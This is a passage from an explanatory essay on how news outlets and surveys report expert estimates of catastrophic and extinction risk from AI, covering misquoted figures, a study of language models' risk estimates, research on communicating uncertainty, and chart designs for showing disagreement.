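The study's probabilities are averages over the panel, so a few high answers could raise an average above 10% even if most experts gave lower probabilities. On average, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes how precisely the study measured the average, not the range of expert opinion. If a hundred experts rated that risk, an interval this wide would imply that they disagreed a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage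 points.

Readers also can't add the probabilities of the 24 risks together, because the risks overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. According to the study, small changes to its definitions of severity could move some risks across the 10% line. Its definition of a catastrophe covers deaths, financial losses and intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. This helps explain why environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10% when the experts assumed practical safeguards.

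Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites the study in support of a "rare agreement among AI experts" that a killer pathogen is the risk to worry about most. Its journalists heard this agreement in private conversations with leaders of the AI industry. The study grouped pathogens with malware and autonomous weapons, so it can't show that pathogens ranked first. Axios also calls such a pathogen plausible but not likely, so the agreement is about which risk deserves the most worry rather than how probable it is.

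### When language models agree

The closest agreement so far seems to be among language models. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 models the general question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, word for word, five times each. The models' median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who took the survey. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among the models and 23.0 among the researchers.

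Part of the difference arises because Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which removes some random variation, while each researcher answered once. Based on the consistency figures he reports, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

The main reason for caution is that the 241 models' answers are not independent. The models come from only 33 developers and were trained on much of the same text, which may include the survey question and its published results. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk notes that others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Developers also train their models to answer sensitive questions in a measured way, which could make the answers more similar.

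A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* estimates have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With *n* = 241 and a correlation of 0.1, the models are worth about ten independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody can measure ρ here, since that would require knowing the true probability. The narrow spread doesn't help either, because a mistake that every model shares moves all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged.

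The models did not simply repeat the survey. Researchers' median answer to this question in 2023 was 5%, not 10%. Their median of 10% from December 2024 was published only in September 2026, after most of the models in the study had been released. Kauk thinks the models' answers more plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Two of his results don't entirely fit this explanation. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate but a higher upper limit for the risk. These patterns might reflect some knowledge of what AI systems can do, but differences in training could also produce them.

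Answers from newer models were even closer together. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. This convergence may only mean that developers have come to use more of the same data and methods, whereas readers might take similar convergence among researchers as a sign of growing knowledge.

The models' answers were also similar when Kauk asked for the most likely main cause of a disaster. Given four options, they chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time and almost never chose malicious use, which researchers in the Cybernews poll chose most often. The questions differ, because Kauk's assumed extinction or a similar disaster, while the poll asked about the main danger of the next ten years. But someone who treats chatbots as a summary of expert opinion would think experts agree much more than the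 surveys show.

A reader who puts the question to three chatbots from three companies and hears 8%, 10% and 12% will probably conclude that experts have settled on about 10%. If she instead asked three researchers picked at random from the December 2024 survey, there would be at least a seven-in-eight chance that one or more of them would say 1% or less, or 25% or more. Kauk warns that AI systems may in this way convey a consensus that people do not share, and suggests testing whether the models still give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

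## Sentences and charts that show the spread, and how readers respond

In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, backed Jacob Coxon's resignation warning. He wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. This is clearer than most personal estimates because it specifies an event and a deadline, but it gives only a lower limit, so Hubinger might believe 11% or 60%. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he added that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better versions of themselves.

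One person's estimate can't show how far experts disagree, so readers learned about that only if a journalist added it.

### One estimate in five articles

The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* explains why optimists feel safe, but doesn't name any or give their estimates. Axios's news report on the panic set Hubinger's estimate beside those of Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. Its explainer, published the same day, covers a wider range of people, from Roman Yampolskiy to Yann LeCun. Bloomberg ran at least two articles. The first, Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, attributes the figure to "one Anthropic researcher". The second, which reached Greek readers through the business site insider.gr, includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

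| Article | How it gives Hubinger's estimate | Other people's figures | Survey results | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L.A. Times | Over 10%, extinction, next decade ("this decade" in the summary) | None | None | Unnamed optimists |
| Axios, news report | Over 10%, extinction, next decade | Hinton, Musk, Amodei | None | None |
| Axios, explainer | "Non-zero chance" of killing off humanity, next decade | Yampolskiy, LeCun, Musk, Amodei, Hinton | Averages for a smaller disaster | LeCun |
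| Ghaffary for Bloomberg | Over 10%, all humans, next decade | Musk, Amodei | None | Unnamed people who suspect marketing |
| Bloomberg, through insider.gr | Over 10%, all humans, next decade | None | Medians for experts and superforecasters | An unnamed forecaster |

Most of these articles gave the event and the time horizon correctly, but few indicated the spread. The figures in the Axios news report, for example, run from 10% to 25%, and none is below the median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey. A reader could easily conclude that AI experts' estimates all fall within that range.

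The explainer has the widest range of opinions, but its only chart could mislead. The bars show experts' average estimates of the probability of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030. The highest is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. In the study behind the chart, a million deaths could count as catastrophic, but readers of an article about the death of all humans are likely to take 21.5% as the chance of extinction. The chart also makes the experts appear to agree, because each bar shows only an average.

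Semafor relied more on words. The headline and summary of *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) contain no number. The next day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) cited Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Leaving out a number avoids false precision, but readers can't convert "meaningful" into a probability.

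Later in the month an L.A. Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), gave the sceptical side. In it, Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the research organisation RAND, argues that predictions of extinction are better understood as prophecies than as forecasts, because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. The newspaper had now published both views, but about three weeks apart, and many readers will have seen only one.

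### Where Hubinger stands among the experts

The second Bloomberg article is the only one of the five that lets readers compare Hubinger with a defined group. It reports a late-spring survey in which FRI asked for the probability that AI causes the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

| By the end of | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
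| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |

Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the median expert's figure for 2050. The real gap is larger, because his estimate is for a narrower event and covers only the decade ending in 2036.

The table also shows that superforecasters still give lower estimates than experts, which readers can't tell from FRI's short summary of the survey. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' median. Since then the superforecasters' median has barely changed, from 2.13% to 2.4%, but the experts' median has fallen from 12% to 5%, perhaps because FRI recruited the experts differently each time.

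Harford also put Hubinger's figure beside forecasts from FRI's language models. He included a forecast of an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, which helps readers judge scale.

Medians of 5% and 2.4% show the difference between two groups but not the differences within them, so a reader can't tell whether Hubinger is an outlier or one of many experts with similar views. TheWrap quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, readers can learn more from this about opinion inside the companies than from another personal estimate, but Marks gave no figures.

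### How the figure changed on the way

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted Hubinger's words in full. Other outlets changed the number, the date or the conditions. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* by Maxwell (2026) changed "more than 10%" to "10%". The article's summary also replaced the decade with "in the future" and added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached to his estimate.

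The most common mistake was to shorten the time horizon. The top of the first L.A. Times article has "this decade" where the text has "the next decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to the next football World Cup. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later described his estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The writers may have merged two posts. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" but gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years.

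The change matters. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance by September 2036 would imply only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044

Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, since he considers current models fairly safe. So his estimate for 2030 could be even lower.

Specialists make similar mistakes. In its announcement of the new risk dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Amodei had put the chance of human extinction at 25%. Axios had quoted him as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that people survive. The institute then compared his figure with the experts' 2% estimate for a catastrophe by 2050. The gap may partly reflect the fact that the estimates were for different events.

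The Irish Times also attributed the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament, 2.1% for a catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, to superforecasters "and other experts". The AI experts in that tournament gave 12% and 3%. Readers therefore saw only one set of low numbers from one of the best sources on expert disagreement.

### "They disagree" and "they agree on a range"

Suppose the lowest answer in a survey is 1% and the highest is 20%. A journalist could write "Experts disagree, with estimates from 1% to 20%" or "Experts agree that the risk is between 1% and 20%". The second sentence is true only if each expert accepts the whole range, which the survey may not show. An expert who firmly believes the risk is 1% thinks 20% is wrong, so the second sentence misstates her view.

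To find out which sentence is true, a survey can ask each person for a range as well as a best estimate. Here are three possible results for two experts:

| Anna's range | Ben's range | Accurate description |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | 1% to 20% | They agree on a range |
| 0.5% to 2% | 10% to 30% | They disagree |
| 0.5% to 10% | 5% to 30% | They lean different ways, but both accept 5% to 10% |

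Most surveys collect only best estimates. A writer can use these to report that the answers ranged from 1% to 20%, but not to claim that anyone agreed on that range.

The choice also affects how much readers trust the experts. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson reported three studies that compared pairs of equally believable sources. One pair agreed but was vague, while the other pair was precise but contradicted each other. Both pairs gave about the same information overall. People preferred the vague sources that agreed, and found the conflicting ones less credible.

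One likely reason is that the two situations suggest different explanations. If two doctors both say that an operation has a 1% to 20% chance of failing, patients may conclude that the outcome is hard to predict. If one doctor says 1% and the other says 20%, patients may suspect that one of them is incompetent or has something to gain. A writer who wants readers to trust AI experts therefore has a motive to say that the experts agree on a range when they actually disagree.

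Professionals also react differently when experts conflict than when experts agree on a range. Laure Cabantous and colleagues, in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), asked American insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. In some scenarios the probability was known precisely, in others experts agreed on a range, and in others they gave precise figures that conflicted. Insurers charged more in both uncertain cases than when the probability was known. For the two catastrophic hazards, floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when experts agreed on a range, but for house fires they charged less. Insurers were protecting their own money, though, so newspaper readers deciding what to think about AI may react differently.

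### What happens when readers see uncertainty

Writers often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will damage trust. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 people. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the number was. Those shown the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of figures.

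This supports printing "1% to 20%" rather than "the exact figure is unclear". It is weaker evidence about expert disagreement, because those experiments tested uncertainty about how precisely one source could measure something. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice compared several kinds of uncertainty in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020). Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, but disagreement among scientists, the kind of uncertainty a reporter on AI risk mostly has to report, tended to have negative effects.

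Research on climate change has tested the opposite message, that experts agree. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of telling people about the scientific consensus that humans are causing climate change, with 10,527 participants. The message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by a sizeable 0.47 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message perceived more agreement than about 68% of those who didn't. The effects on people's own beliefs about the climate were much smaller, between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, and the message did not directly increase support for public action.

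Supporters of such messages call perceived consensus a gateway belief because they think that learning that scientists agree gradually changes people's other views. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studied how people form beliefs about science, disputed this in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He reanalysed an influential American experiment and found that people who read the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The 27-country results fall between these positions, with small effects on belief but no direct effect on support for action.

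AI experts don't agree on the probability of a catastrophe the way climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so a writer can't honestly claim a similar consensus. But in the climate experiments, even a true and simple statement of agreement changed readers' own opinions very little, so an honest report of disagreement may also affect them less than writers fear.

Most experiments on AI have not tested how readers respond to a spread of expert probabilities. For *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), for example, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments in which they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout.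 This counts against a complaint in much of the September coverage that talk of extinction distracts from job losses or misinformation. However, the experiments measured readers' worries, not how governments or newsrooms divide their attention. The best evidence on how readers respond to a spread of expert probabilities comes from insurance, climate change and official statistics.

Individual readers' reactions can at least suggest what to test. Hanania looked at percentiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from the AI Impacts survey and concluded that "the field can't agree on anything". The philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote in an extract from her book *Prophecy*, published in The Irish Times, that predictions are all over the place because we are clueless. Both treat the spread as a reason to set the numbers aside. But by the percentiles Hanania quotes, at least three-quarters of the respondents gave 1%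 or more. Véliz's conclusion rests partly on a comparison of two forecasts, and some of the spread between them comes from the questions, since one is about the death of most of humanity by 2200 and the other about the death of at least a tenth by 2100.

According to Axios, a 10% estimate sounds to people outside the field like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would assume that such a figure came from tests and accident records. Readers who assume the same about p(doom) will be surprised to learn that other experts give figures a hundred times lower, and may then distrust all the estimates. It seems safer to explain from the start that the estimates are personal judgements.

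### Five ways to draw the same answers

Suppose a researcher asks 60 experts for the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and 20 reply:

| Group | Answers in percent | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 12 university researchers | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 | 1.5% |
| 8 safety researchers | 2, 5, 10, 20, 20, 30, 50, 80 | 20% |
| All 20 | | 5% |

**The range from the lowest to the highest estimate** is the shortest way to show the spread. Here it is 0% to 80%, but without two of the respondents it would be 0.1% to 50%. Adding respondents can widen this range but never narrow it, so a large survey will usually look more divided than a small one even if opinion is the same.

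Readers who see only a range also differ in how they imagine the values are spread within it. *At Home on the Range?* (Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues, 2015) reports three studies that found this. People who were better with numbers were more likely to picture something like a bell curve, with most of the values near the middle. For "0% to 80%", a bell curve would put most experts around 40%, but none of the 20 answered between 30% and 50%, and 12 answered 5% or less. Simple graphics made readers' assumptions about the spread more alike. Adding a best estimate also helped some readers, but it led more of them to picture a bell curve, which would again be wrong here.

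**A median with percentiles** tells readers where the middle of the group lies. The median is 5%, and the middle half of the answers run from 1% to 20%. A box plot draws this as a box from 1% to 20% with a line at 5%. It hides any gaps within the box and, unless the chart also marks the extremes, the two experts who answered 50% or more. Stephanie Lem and colleagues reported in *On the Misinterpretation of Histograms and Box Plots* (2013) that students often misread box plots by taking a larger area to mean more observations. On a linear axis, the part of this box above the median is nearly four times as long as the part below it, although each holds about a quarter of the answers.

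**A dot for every respondent** shows all the answers, so readers can see the cluster near zero and count the people who answered 50% or more. With thousands of respondents, each dot can stand for ten or twenty people. Research on bus timetables suggests that readers handle dots well. In *When (ish) Is My Bus?* (2016), Matthew Kay and colleagues found that people's estimates of a bus's arrival chances varied somewhat less with dots than with smooth curves. In a 2018 experiment by Michael Fernandes and colleagues, dots and cumulative curves both helped people better decide when to leave for the bus.

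In the bus charts, however, each dot stood for an equally likely arrival time, so people could count dots to get a probability. Counting dots in a survey chart gives a share of experts. A reader who sees eight of 20 dots at 10% or higher might conclude that there is a 40% chance of catastrophe. Decrypt confused the same two quantities when it reported a median probability of 5% as 5% of researchers. The simplest way to prevent this confusion is to print "each dot is one expert's answer" on the chart.

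**A cumulative curve** of these answers would reach 70% at the 10% mark, because 14 of the 20 experts answered 10% or less. Readers can choose their own threshold, so an official can see how many experts put the risk at 1% or more. But clusters of answers appear only as steep stretches, which are hard to notice without practice. Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan tested nine displays for *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* (1987) and found that a cumulative curve alone could badly mislead some people about the mean. They recommended placing an ordinary distribution directly above it, on the same horizontal scale, and marking the mean on both.

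**Separate panels for each group** show the difference between the university researchers' median of 1.5% and the safety researchers' median of 20%, which a combined chart hides. The overall median of 5% is far from both and depends on how many people from each group replied. If twice as many university researchers had answered in the same proportions, it would have fallen to 3% without anyone changing their mind. Separate panels can lead readers to see two camps, especially if they show only the medians and so leave out the university researcher who answered 20% and the safety researcher who answered 2%. Panels that plot every answer as a dot show the overlap.

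For a survey of this size, two rows of dots with a line at each median seem best. They use the display that works well in the bus experiments and also show the groups, and readers don't need to understand percentiles. For a large survey aimed at specialists, a cumulative curve for each group would take less space and could be read more exactly.

### The same answers at three lengths

A headline for the invented survey might be:

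> Experts far apart on risk of AI catastrophe, with most answers from 1% to 20%

Fourteen of the 20 answers lie in that range. "Far apart" tells readers that the experts disagree, and "most" tells them that some answers lie outside the range. The headline has no room for the date or the definition of a catastrophe, so the first sentence of the article has to supply them:

> In May, 20 experts estimated how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 5%, but six said 1% or less and six said 20% or more.

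Counts of people work better than percentages here. "Six" is easier to picture than "30%", and a count avoids mixing percentages of people with percentage probabilities in one sentence. Giving the same number of people on each side also shows the spread without favouring the optimists or the pessimists.

A short paragraph can add the groups and the missing answers:

> Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In a May survey of 20 experts, the median estimate was 5%, but six said 1% or less and six said 20% or more. The eight who work on AI safety gave a median of 20%, compared with 1.5% for the twelve university researchers, though the two groups' estimates overlapped. No such disaster has ever happened, so these are personal judgements. Another 40 experts did not reply and may think differently.

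The chart beside it would have two rows of dots, one for each group, above a horizontal axis with 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% equally spaced. The answer of 0% would have its own column to the left of a break in the axis. A short vertical line would mark each group's median, and the caption would read, "Each dot is one expert's opinion, not a measurement." A reader who looked only at the chart would still learn that safety researchers tend to be more worried and that experts within each group disagree.

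The same data would also support "Experts warn of up to 80% chance of AI catastrophe" and "Typical expert sees one-in-20 risk". The first is based on one person's answer. The second is accurate as a median, but it implies that most of a divided group held one view, when only three of the 20 answered 5%.

### The objection that this is too long for news

A headline or a sentence can show that experts disagree, even though a push notification can't hold a distribution and few editors will print a chart with every story about AI. The headline above has 15 words, one more than Maxwell's headline about Hubinger, and the sentence with the median and the two groups of six has 36. Bloomberg fitted two groups and three dates into a general article about whether AI will kill everyone.

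Even where there is room for only one number, a small change in wording can make a report accurate. Maxwell's headline would have been correct with "over" before "10%". Shendruk and the Irish Times could have fixed their dates by writing "2036" instead of "2030". For an individual's estimate, the most useful addition is a comparison, such as "Hubinger's estimate is at least five times what the median expert in a recent survey gave for a less severe disaster by 2050."

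### False balance

Some people worry that any emphasis on disagreement will repeat a mistake from climate coverage, in which reporters gave a few dissenters the same space as a large majority. Derek Koehler tested the effect of this kind of balance in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told all participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling strong agreement from weak agreement, even though they had seen the same count. On issues where experts mostly agreed, they were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy.

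So in articles about AI risk, a good chart may not make up for badly chosen quotations. An article that quotes Yampolskiy and LeCun will suggest two equal and opposite camps, even if it also prints the survey results. In the invented survey, quoting only the experts who said 0% and 80% would leave out the other 18. A better article would also quote someone near the median and say how many people share each view. Experts near the middle are often less quotable, but without them readers have no example of what a typical respondent believes.

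False balance and leaving out the disagreement both misrepresent how many people hold each view. Printing the number of people who hold each view avoids both errors.

### Disagreement as a reason to do nothing

A stronger objection is that readers may take disagreement as a reason to wait. In a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental rules (*Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*, 2014). Readers who learn that AI experts' estimates range from 0% to 80% may well respond the same way.

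Hiding the disagreement would be a poor solution, since anyone can find LeCun's views in a minute, and readers who feel misled may stop listening to warnings. Writers can also report the judgements that experts share. According to the Bloomberg article, FRI's more optimistic and more pessimistic forecasters agreed that the risk would be much lower if AI advanced more slowly and society had time to adapt. Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when FRI told them to assume rapid progress. A writer can accurately say that forecasters disagree about the size of the risk but agree that faster progress would raise it, which is more useful to a government than either half alone.

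Low estimates also don't show that action is unnecessary. One reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If an expert says 1% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate isn't a reason not to regulate. Researchers can reveal such assumptions by asking experts to estimate the risk with and without new rules, and reporters can mention them in a clause.

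### Numbers that look like measurements

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, make the more basic complaint that any number lends authority to a guess, even when the forecaster doesn't mean to mislead. People tend to find a risk more credible when it is expressed as a number than in words, because most of the probabilities they see come from some tested method. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before discussing the figure. Shendruk similarly says that Hubinger's 10% sounds as if he knows something the rest of us don't.

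A chart with 20 dots could make this worse by making guesses look like data. It could also help, because a reader who sees answers from 0% to 80% can hardly believe that all the experts have measured the risk. A reader shown only "10%" wouldn't see that disagreement. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger with estimates of AI risk. An easy experiment would be to show some readers one expert's figure and others the full set of dots, then ask both groups how the experts arrived at their numbers.

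Harford asks whether trading p(doom) figures starts serious conversations or helps people avoid them. He recalls a mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. A report on AI risk could fail in the same way if it showed the exact spread of opinion but left out the reasons. Adding one sentence to the paragraph above would help: "Those who gave low figures mostly doubted that AI could overcome human resistance, while those who gave high figures expected it to improve faster than people could control it." The writer would have to base such a sentence on the experts' own explanations, so the survey has to ask for them.
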